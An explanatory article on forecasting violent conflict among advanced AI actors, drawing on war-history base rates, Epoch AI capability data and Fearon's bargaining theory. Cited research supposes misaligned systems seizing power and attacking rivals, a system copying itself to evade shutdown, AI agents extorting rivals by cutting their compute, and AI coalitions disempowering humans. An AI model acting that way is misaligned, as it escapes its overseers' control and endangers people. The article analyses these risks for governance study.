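# How likely is violent conflict among several advanced AI actors?

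## Which conflict is being forecast

Conflict among advanced AI actors is studied in AI safety and AI governance, fields concerned with how AI could cause serious harm and how developers and governments can respond. An AI actor is either an AI system that acts on its own goals, or a company, state or other group that acts through AI systems. A single actor that controlled the world would have no rival to fight, but if several hold power at once, they will compete, and the competition could turn violent.

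The likelihood of violent conflict among advanced AI actors depends first on what "conflict" means. The word can cover anything from a lawsuit between two companies' software agents to a war that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. Two forecasters with the same view of the future may give estimates of 90% and 1% because they have different events in mind.

### Where the question came from

In 1951 Alan Turing imagined that thinking machines would talk with one another and eventually take control, with the machines on one side and people on the other. Critch and Krueger (2020), who quote him in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk still dealt with one human giving instructions to one AI system. They doubted that this arrangement would last. Once a powerful system works well for one user, its makers can earn money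 by selling copies, rival laboratories have good reason to build their own, and outsiders will want a share of the control. They call this expectation the multiplicity thesis.

Critch and Krueger then describe a war between AI systems that humanity does not survive. The systems might be fighting on behalf of developers who are at war with each other, or the developers might not have expected or intended the war, or at least its intensity. The war could kill everyone even if people were not the target. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, but humans need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, and a large enough fight could push the planet outside that range. Critch and Krueger suggest that "peacekeeping" AI systems might stop such a war, or that developers might recall their systems if they were warned in time. They add that peace among the machines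 would not be enough to make people safe, because an unexpected coalition of AI systems could also cost humanity its power. They say they are not predicting any of this, and they attach no probability to it.

That missing number affects whether one superintelligent system or many would be better for humanity. In a draft paper on how many such systems to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people can look for allies among the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore prefer a world with many systems, but concede that this preference depends on persistent conflict being rare.

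### The basic terms

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several AI actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest, while in a unipolar scenario a single actor is in charge. The usual route to a unipolar scenario is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. Whether any actor gets such a lead may depend on how fast AI improves. In a slow takeoff, AI takes years to go from roughly human level to far beyond human ability, which gives rivals time to keep pace and respond. In a fast takeoff, this takes days or weeks.

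An AI system's principal is the person or body it acts for. A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, and misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. An intent-aligned system can still be dangerous to everyone except its principal, since the principal may want a war.

Institutions are the laws, courts, property rights, treaties and enforcement bodies that actors use to settle disputes without force. People disagree about whether institutions would still work between AI systems much more capable than humans.

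### Four pairings

The most familiar case is states fighting each other with the help of AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palantir has built military planning tools on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and that the US Department of Defense has evaluated such models for the same purpose. Humans decide whether to fight in these conflicts, although the paper warns that fragile or aggressive systems in the chain of command could cause rapid, unintended escalation. A forecast that includes every war in which either army uses AI will soon cover nearly all wars.

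In the next pairing, AI systems fight for their principals and choose the means themselves. One company's system might break into a rival's system and cut its computing resources to force a concession, a form of extortion that Hammond and colleagues describe. If the rival's system runs a power network or a hospital, people can die. This can happen even if both systems are perfectly intent-aligned because, as Hammond and colleagues stress, aligning each AI agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

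Misaligned AI systems could also fight each other without either side acting on behalf of humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first general AI system to seek power for itself would have a motive to attack every potential rival as soon as it could, because any of them might later stop its plans. Later systems would have a motive to prepare defences. Humanity might then become what they call a "civilian casualty".

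Last, AI systems could fight humans. Critch and Krueger raise the possibility that a misaligned system copies itself to other machines before its operators can shut it down. If the operators used force against the copies and the system struck back, that would be violent conflict. But Critch and Krueger also describe how humans could go extinct without a fight, in an economy of automated companies that no longer needs human workers or customers, and whose waste and consumption of resources slowly make the Earth unlivable. Someone who expects extinction by that path can consistently think war is unlikely.

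A crisis could start between one pair of opponents and spread to another. For example, a war between states could become a war between their AI systems as commanders hand over more of the decisions. Critch and Krueger also consider a human conflict that damages society's ability to cope so badly that an AI system people had lived with safely becomes deadly, even though the system has not changed.

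### Conflict in the broad sense, and violence

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. A setting is mixed-motive if the parties' goals partly overlap, so they can gain by cooperating but are still tempted to compete. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no party can do better without another doing worse.

Suppose two companies' AI agents dispute a patent worth $10 million and go to court. The judge splits the money equally, but each side has spent $1 million on lawyers, so each ends up with $4 million. If they had split the money equally at the start, each would have had $5 million. The lawsuit is therefore off the frontier and counts as conflict. A settlement of $7 million to $3 million would be on the frontier, even if it looks unfair, because neither side could do better without making the other worse off.

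The definition covers wars, but also overfished lakes and governments that undercut each other's regulations. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it is broader than common usage. Costly conflict, a closely related term, means an outcome that every party likes less than some settlement they could have reached. Violent conflict is much narrower and means physical force, or a cyber or biological attack with comparable effects, that kills people or destroys what they depend on.

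Conflict in the broad sense is already easy to find. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which groups of AI agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models in the 2024 study had a survival rate of only 54%. In nearly half of the cases, the agents used up the resource until it collapsed, though nobody was hurt.

Two honest forecasts based on the same assumptions can be far apart if they define conflict differently. As an invented example, suppose that AI agents with different owners have a million disputes a year, that one in a thousand ends in avoidable waste, and that one in a billion ends in killing. There would then be about a thousand conflicts a year in the broad sense, so the chance of at least one would be close to 100%. The chance of a killing would be about 0.1% a year, or 1% over a decade.

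The broad definition can also exclude some violence. If an AI system could seize everything from humans without losing anything itself, nobody could then make the humans better off without making the system worse off. The result would be on the Pareto frontier, so Hammond and colleagues would not count it as conflict. Real fights nearly always destroy something both sides value, which is why it is puzzling that rational rivals fight at all. Still, an attacker that expects an easy victory has little to gain from a settlement, and people worry about this situation most with very capable AI.

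### How many actors are near the front

A multipolar scenario needs several actors of comparable power. The best public evidence covers only the test scores of AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

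That count exaggerates the turnover among companies, because a developer's new model can overtake its own earlier one. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All except Gemini are OpenAI's, so in two of the four changes the lead passed from one OpenAI model to another.

The scores themselves say more about the distance between rivals. These are from Epoch AI's data of late May 2026:

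| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 155.79–167.47 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 154.43–164.92 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18 | 153.09–164.09 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 155.11 | 151.48–163.68 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 |

About four points separate the four American developers. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so four points amount to three or four months of progress, and the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the order is unclear. The four developers are therefore close rivals in a forecast about companies, but they count as one actor in a forecast about states because they all answer to the same government. The gap that matters in a forecast about states is between the United States and China.

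Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so the lag in months depends a good deal on the method of conversion. For cyber capabilities, which are the closest to an actual attack, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. A model half a year behind can still do harm. In another test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight leader in cyber, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A small group with a downloaded model can therefore be an AI actor too, at least for some kinds of harm.

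These figures support the view that no developer is far ahead at present, but they are weaker evidence about power. An index of test scores leaves out chips, money and weapons, and it can leave out models that a developer has not released. For example, Epoch's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system without a score.

What a lead of some months is worth depends on how quickly its holder could use it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put this into a simple model. One system ends up alone if

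attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is the second system's delay behind the first, and the other two quantities are the times needed to prepare and carry out a successful attack or defence. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack that takes 30 and a defence that takes 3, the probability falls to about 0.3%. (Both results allow for some random variation around the averages.) The model assumes a leader that wants to disable all its rivals for good, and no current developer's place on the index shows that it could. But the same lag of four to seven months could leave several powers standing if a decisive attack takes years to prepare, and only one if it takes a week.

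### What a forecast must fix

Two forecasts of AI conflict are comparable only if they agree on four points.

1. The actors. The forecaster has to choose among the four pairings or say that any of them will do, and has to decide whether AI must help to cause the fighting or whether it is enough that one side uses it.
2. The threshold of harm. A single death, a thousand deaths and the end of the human species are different events, and conflict in the broad sense needs no deaths at all.
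3. The period. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty.
4. The conditions assumed. A 20% chance of violence *given* a multipolar scenario contributes only 10 percentage points to the overall risk if that scenario itself has a 50% chance. The same goes for assuming a slow takeoff, intent-aligned systems or working institutions.

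## Taking a starting rate from the history of war

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a first estimate, before considering what makes the new case different. To calculate it, they choose a type of event, count how often it happened and divide by the number of chances it had to happen, usually the number of years. There has been no war between advanced AI systems, so the nearest substitute is the history of wars between states. That history is a reasonable guide to conflict between states that fight with the help of AI, but a poor guide to conflict between misaligned AI systems.

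The starting rate is simple to calculate, but it depends heavily on choices such as which wars to count. The same two centuries of records give a 41% chance that at least one new war between states begins in a given year, but only about a 0.6% chance that one as deadly as the Second World War does.

### What the main datasets count

Most long-run estimates use the Correlates of War project. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* gives the project's definition of an interstate war as a series of sustained battles between the armed forces of two or more states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The project also keeps a wider list of "militarized interstate disputes", which includes threats and displays of force. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset used the narrower list of wars in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) and counted 95 that began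 between 1823 and 2003. On average, one began every 1.91 years, but the gaps ranged from less than a year to 18 years.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) covers the period since 1946 and includes much smaller fights. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines a state-based conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties use armed force, at least one of them is the government of a state, and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. A conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year counts as a war. Because the count restarts each January, a dispute that kills 30 people between November and February may not qualify as a conflict, although it would if the same number died between June and September. A single event can be enough, as with the 1998 Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland.

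UCDP designed these rules for conflicts between people, and they would exclude some AI conflicts. If two companies' AI systems fought and killed bystanders, no government would be a party, so the event would not be a state-based conflict. A misaligned AI system at war with a government might not count either, since Pettersson defines an opposition organisation as a group of people who have announced a name for themselves. A rate based on UCDP data is therefore weak evidence about how likely such conflicts are, and a future UCDP count could miss them.

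According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), 65 state-based conflicts were active in 2025, the most since the series began, and 13 of them were wars. *Organized violence 1989-2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues) counted 61 conflicts in 2024 and 59 in 2023. Organised violence of all kinds killed around 244,600 people in 2025, and the war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700.

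Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, which is also a record and up from two in 2023. They include the fighting between India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

*Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) places the 65 conflicts in only 35 countries, and one state can appear several times. DW points out that Israel was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon and Iran and against the Houthis in Yemen. Many of the conflicts are also years old, so the total depends on how long conflicts last as well as on how often they start. A forecast of whether AI actors will begin to fight needs the rate of new conflicts, so Clauset's count of wars by the year they began is more useful here than UCDP's larger and more recent total.

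### Whether major war has become rarer

If wars are less common than they used to be, an average over two centuries is too high a starting rate. The Modern War Institute calls *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, the most notable statement of the view that war has declined. A book review on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes the decline in his account as jagged, reversible and mostly post-1945. In this account, people are still inclined to violence, but strong states and the growth of trade have given them fewer reasons to act on it.

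The raw counts seem to support his view. Clauset calls a war large if it is in the deadliest quarter of the 95, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Scholars call the second period the long peace.

Part of the dispute is whether to adjust war deaths for the size of the world's population at the time, as Pinker does. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that this inflates the death tolls of old wars. In their table, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million of the roughly 240 million people then alive, which becomes 389 million deaths when scaled to a population of 7.2 billion. The Second World War's 73 million deaths become 228 million. The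 adjustment therefore ranks the rebellion above the Second World War, although Cirillo and Taleb think the rebellion's death toll could be ten times too high.

Dividing by population is right for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war, but wrong for estimating the chance that a war breaks out because, as Clauset points out, it implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally more violent.

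Dividing by pairs of states has a similar effect. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, so if the number of wars each year stays the same, the rate per pair falls by a factor of 16. Many of the new pairs could hardly fight anyway. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller said that the break-up of empires into small, weak and distant states had reduced the opportunity for war. A rate per pair of AI systems would have the same problem, because a thousand AI agents form almost half a million pairs, most of which will have nothing to fight over.

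### How long a peace proves something

Even with an agreed divisor, a quiet period may be luck. Large wars are rare, and a few of them cause most of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, including some mass killings by dictators. The largest were so much larger than the rest that the usual formulas gave an infinite average. That cannot be right, since no war can kill more people than there are. They therefore transformed each casualty figure Y with

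φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest conflict considered and H is the world's population. For ordinary wars the formula changes almost nothing, but it stretches the scale near H so that the upper limit moves off to infinity. They could then fit a standard distribution for extreme events and convert the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the estimated true average was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the 17.7 million in the historical sample. The record probably understates how bad wars can get, because the worst possible ones are too rare to have happened yet.

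Cirillo and Taleb also looked at the gaps between large conflicts since 1500. The gaps fitted a process in which the chance of a new war is the same every year, however long ago the last one was. Cirillo later wrote in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace therefore mean nothing statistically. This finding is a stronger objection to the claim that war has declined over five centuries than to the decline Pinker mostly has in mind, which covers only 70 of the 515 years. Cirillo and Taleb accept that a trend could exist over a shorter period.

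Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the relative peace since 1945 could have arisen by chance. He kept the years in which the 95 recorded wars began and gave each war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. He repeated this many times to produce artificial histories in which the chance of a war being large did not change in 1945. Of these histories, 62% contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the post-war period, with five or fewer large wars in 64 years or more. About 11% contained ten or more large wars within 27 years, as in the period of the two world wars. A constant risk of large wars would therefore often produce a long peace, and could also produce a period like that of the world wars.

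Clauset also used the model to project that, if large wars continued at their post-war rate of one every 12.8 years, the peace would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from a chance lull. He told Nautilus that the figure was 100 to 140 years, and that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and where, might shorten it.

The test is less damaging to Pinker than it first appears. The 62% comes from looking for a quiet stretch anywhere in the record, but someone who expected a change in the 1940s for a particular reason, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons, can test that period alone. If 24 large wars fall at random across the 181 years from 1823 to 2003, the chance that five or fewer land in the last 64 is about 10%. That hints at a decline, but it is above the 5% threshold statisticians usually use, and starting the count in 1940 leaves out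 the Second World War, which makes a decline easier to find. Clauset says his model can rule out only a dramatic change. He also finds it a mystery that the rate could stay so level while population, trade and weapons changed so much.

Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion with a shorter calculation. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he found about two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries, meaning wars that engulf the major powers. That is a 2% chance a year. At that rate, the chance of going 70 years without one by luck is 24% (0.98^70). The chance of going 150 years is 5%, which is why Braumoeller said the world would need 150 years without such a war to establish a trend.

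Braumoeller did find changes in the rate of smaller conflicts. *Only the Dead* (2019), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), puts the median rate at which states started conflicts four times higher at the end of the Cold War than in 1815, leaving aside the jumps during the world wars. The rate then fell by more than half. Braumoeller links such changes to international orders, groups of states that accept common rules. According to Law & Liberty's review of the book, an order makes war less likely among its members and more likely with outsiders, and the most peaceful periods were those in which one order prevailed. If that holds for AI actors, the starting rate should be higher for two rival blocs of AI developers than if a single system of rules covered both.

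Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) compared the 65 conflicts of 2025 with Pinker's claim that wars are becoming rarer, but they do not settle the question because most are far too small to be evidence about major war. The war in Ukraine is relevant, since its death toll for 2025 alone is more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. One war cannot establish a trend, but this one makes it harder to justify lowering the historical rate.

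A count of zero needs to be interpreted with particular care. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that no proxy war of the Cold War grew into a war between the great powers. In their view, the risk was high throughout, and leaders contained it, sometimes barely, because they could communicate directly and had hours to decide. The record is consistent with that view, since even a 2% annual risk leaves a 40% chance of 45 years without such a war. Kempkey and colleagues add that AI may shorten the time for decisions, in which case the count of zero would be a poor guide to future risk even if it was due to leaders' skill rather than luck.

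Escalation is another reason to keep small and large wars apart. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, by Clauset, Walter and colleagues, examined how the intensity of fighting changed within wars between 1946 and 2008. It found that wars became large mainly by escalating, rather than by starting out intense or lasting a long time. The rate of large wars is therefore the rate of new wars multiplied by the chance that one escalates. AI could raise the chance of escalation without changing the rate of new wars, in which case the number of wars would look normal until one of them grew.

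### From a yearly rate to a longer period

Let h be the chance of at least one event in a year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T, as long as h stays the same and one year does not affect the next. The chance of at least one event is then

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

For an illustrative h of 0.5%, P is about 5% over 10 years and 22% over 50. The illustration is close to a real case. Clauset's model gives about one war on the scale of the Second World War every 161 years, or 0.6% a year. The formula turns the historical rates into these figures:

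| Event | Source of the rate | One year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new interstate war (1,000 or more battle deaths) | Clauset, 1823–2003 | 41% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| Large interstate war (26,625 or more) | Clauset, 1823–1939 | 15% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Large interstate war (26,625 or more) | Clauset, 1940–2003 | 7.5% | 54% | 98% |
| Systemic war | Braumoeller, past five centuries | 2% | 18% | 64% |
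| War as deadly as the Second World War | Clauset, 1823–2003 | 0.6% | 6% | 27% |

The one-year chance of a large war is slightly lower than the average number of large wars per year because some years have more than one. The ten-year chance is 80% or 54%, depending on one's view of the long peace. It depends far more on how deadly a war must be to count, ranging from over 99% to 6%.

These rates are a baseline, so a forecaster who wants to count only the wars that AI causes has to estimate how many AI would add.

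Uncertainty about h also matters more as the period grows. Suppose a forecaster thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The average is still 0.5%, and the 50-year chance hardly changes, at 21%. But the 500-year chance is 69%, compared with 92% for a known h of 0.5%, because if h is 0.1%, peace may well last the whole period. Some people think 500 years is the right period to use for AI.

### Calendar years or machine years

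AI systems may think much faster than people and so make many more decisions in a year. If wars arise from decisions, one calendar year could then contain many years' worth of crises. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept their usual spacing but "on digital rather than biological timescales", a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of them to reach old age. They conclude that people would be secure only with an extremely stable peace and firm protection for their property.

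The economist Robin Hanson raised a related worry in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of "ems", copies of human brains that run on computers. A typical em might live through a thousand years in one calendar year. Humans who owned property in that society could lose it if the ems' civilisation became unstable, and stability is hard to promise over tens of thousands of em years.

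Under this formula, if events ran ten times faster, 50 calendar years would carry 500 years' worth of risk, and with h at 0.5% the chance of war would rise from 22% to about 92%. At the speed of Hanson's typical em, the chance would pass 99% within one calendar year.

People who prefer calendar time point out that wars do not seem to have become much more frequent over the past two centuries, even though economic growth has sped up enormously and a larger population has made more decisions every year. They also doubt that the speed of thought determines how often wars happen. A society whose members thought a hundred times faster than people do, but each acted only once a century, would probably have fewer wars than ours. And they expect buyers of AI to choose quality over speed for the most important decisions. GPT-4 produced text more slowly than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but many people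 preferred it.

The historical claim fits some measures of war better than others. In Clauset's data, wars began at a steady rate from 1823 to 2003, which supports the claim. Braumoeller's data fit it less well, because the rate of conflict quadrupled before it fell. But the world economy grew far more than fourfold over the same period, so neither dataset is evidence that war keeps pace with growth.

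A more serious objection is that history offers no test of whether faster thinking makes wars more frequent. Growth made people richer and more numerous, but it didn't make them think faster. A cabinet in 1914 needed about as long to talk through a crisis as a cabinet does now, and larger states may even need longer to reach agreement. If the number of major strategic decisions per year barely changed, the subjective-time view also predicts a steady rate of war. There are also so few wars to count, and so many other things changed, that a threefold effect in either direction could go undetected. Nothing in the record comes close to a thousandfold increase in the speed of thinking.

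Both views fit on one scale, which is the share of the time between wars that consists of thinking. Suppose that thinking, negotiating and deciding take up 90% of that time, and the other 10% goes on things AI cannot speed up, such as moving troops. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the gap between wars shrinks to 0.1 + 0.9/1,000, or about a tenth of its old length. Wars then come about ten times as often, which is the 92% case. If thinking takes up only half the time, the gap shrinks to about half, and the 50-year chance is 39%. These shares are invented, but they show that the slow steps limit how much more often wars can happen. Attacks on computer networks have few slow steps, while an invasion has many, so a single multiplier for all kinds of AI conflict is probably wrong.

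### Counting by shifts of power

Another way around the problem is to count wars per shift of power instead of per year. This makes sense if wars tend to follow changes in who is strongest, for reasons that bargaining theory explains. The best-known count of this kind is in *Destined for War* (2017), by the political scientist Graham Allison. He listed 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990.

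Twelve out of 16 is 75%, but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 93%, even if it was drawn fairly. Critics doubt that it was. Nobody has a complete list of power transitions, and historians write most about the rivalries that led to war, so peaceful transitions are easy to leave out. For instance, China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 without a war, and the pair is not among the 16. If Allison had missed 14 peaceful cases, the true share would be 12 out of 30, or 40%. Some of the cases he included are also doubtful. Japan fought the United States in 1941, but its economy was far smaller than the American one and not close to overtaking it.

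Both cases since 1945 ended without war, while 12 of the 14 earlier cases ended in war. Nuclear weapons may explain the difference, but two cases are too few to show that they do.

Allison's share is also a rate per transition, so it can't be compared directly with an annual rate. If a transition lasts 50 years, a 75% chance of war is equivalent to 2.7% a year. If it lasts 20 years, the annual rate is 6.7%. AI could shorten transitions further or bring several in quick succession. A forecaster who uses a rate per transition doesn't have to decide how fast the machines experience time. With three transitions in a decade and a 20% chance of war in each, the chance of at least one war would be 49%.

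The hard part is then deciding what counts as a transition. The count should include only shifts that change what one side could take from the other by force. A better test score is not enough, since the lead on Epoch AI's index has passed between developers many times without a war between them.

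## Finding the reasons rational rivals would fight

Power can shift without a war, so a shift alone does not explain why two sides fight instead of settling. Fighting destroys things that both sides could have kept if they had agreed on the likely outcome in advance and divided what was in dispute accordingly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon calls why they fight despite these losses the central puzzle about war.

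Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon accepts that such cases are important but sets them aside to ask whether rational sides that suffer the full losses would still fight. More capable AI systems should fight less if war always requires a mistake, but capability alone will not prevent war if rational sides can also have reasons to fight.

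### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory or a supply of computing power. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability p, but A loses cA and B loses cB from the fighting itself, measured in the same units. On average, A gets p − cA from war and B gets 1 − p − cB.

If they settle instead, A receives a share x and B receives 1 − x. A prefers this to war when x is more than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means that x is less than p + cB. Both therefore do better than war with any share for A in the range

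p − cA < x < p + cB.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the amount war would destroy, so some deal exists whenever fighting would destroy anything.

If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and fighting would lose each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, and the other 0.2 is lost. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. If A takes 0.6, each side is 0.1 better off than it would be by fighting.

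The result depends on neither side liking a gamble for its own sake, and on the prize being divisible. A throne or a holy site is hard to divide. Fearon thinks this is rarely an obstacle, because the sides can pay each other, bring in other issues or take turns. Powell (2006) shows that there is a bargaining range even when the prize can't be divided. For example, A and B could draw lots for the holy site, with a 60% chance for A. That is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, more than either expects from war. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and could still expect to gain by fighting.

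The costs in the formula are only those that the decision-makers care about. If a fight between two AI systems would kill human bystanders, those deaths widen the range only if at least one system, or its principal, cares about them. AI could also lower the costs of fighting. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than defences, coercion between AI systems could become cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect. If the costs in the example fell to 0.01 each, the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61. A deal would still be possible, but a small disagreement about p would be enough to prevent it.

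### Disagreement about who would win

If the costs stay at 0.1 each, but A believes its chance of winning is 0.8 while B believes A's chance is 0.5, then A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will give up no more than 0.6, so no share satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined costs. Here the gap is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2.

Japan and Russia were in roughly this position in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two estimates added up to about 1.5 instead of 1. Japan had excellent intelligence on the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia might have offered concessions if it had been better informed, but it had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and if Japan had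 explained its plan, the plan would have been less likely to work.

One reason rational rivals might fight, according to Fearon, is that they have private information and incentives to misrepresent it. A weak side gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong side may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise, so statements alone are unconvincing. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

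Two sides can also fight when they agree completely about p. Suppose p is 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. If A demands 0.7, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will accept only if its costs are high, which A thinks is 60% likely. Since A expects a payoff of 0.5 from war, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A, which is more than the 0.7 it could get for certain. A therefore rationally demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

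AI could add to both kinds of uncertainty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements of them are imprecise. It adds that a secret cyberattack could compromise one side before a confrontation, causing that side to overestimate its strength.

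Fearon suspects that disagreements about strength come more often from people's limited ability to analyse a complicated war than from secret information. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of winning because the other side refused to back down, although a fully rational leader would. AI advisers might correct that error and make war less likely, provided the leaders believed them.

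### Promises that a stronger side would break

In a commitment problem, a settlement fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. The most important example is a preventive attack, which a side launches because it expects to become weaker. A simplified version of Fearon's model has two periods, each with a prize worth 1, and both sides care about the second period as much as the first.

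The declining side would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 later. War costs it c in either period, and a side that wins now keeps both prizes. If the declining side attacks now, it expects

2p1 − c.

If it waits, the most the rising side can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising side dictates terms, and it offers only what the declining side could get by fighting, which is p2 − c. The best possible peace is therefore worth

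1 + p2 − c.

The declining side attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. The cost appears in both and cancels, which leaves

2p1 − p2 > 1.

With p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.3, the left side is 1.3, so the declining actor attacks. With p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0.5, the left side is 0.7, so peace holds.

The war in the first case is wasteful, and both sides know it. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, the declining side expects 1.5 from attacking and the rising side expects 0.3. Both would do better with a split of 1.6 and 0.4 over the two periods. To deliver that split, the rising side would have to hand over 0.6 in the second period, when it could get away with handing over only 0.2. The rising side would like to promise the 0.6, but the declining side has no reason to believe it. Fearon emphasises that the declining side may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept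 later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

The cost cancels only while c is no larger than p2. Above that, the declining side gets nothing in the second period, because its share cannot fall below zero, and it attacks only if 2p1 − c is more than 1. With p1 = 0.8, it would not start a war that costs it more than 0.6. Nuclear retaliation would surely cost more than that, so the risk of preventive war between nuclear powers depends heavily on whether AI could protect a country from retaliation.

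Fearon contends in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing apparently harmless research, particularly if policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving very fast. Delaney is more worried, and in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* he sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any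 state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

This disagreement is largely about what leaders will believe, and when. A government that does not expect p2 to fall has no preventive motive to fight, however large the real shift turns out to be.

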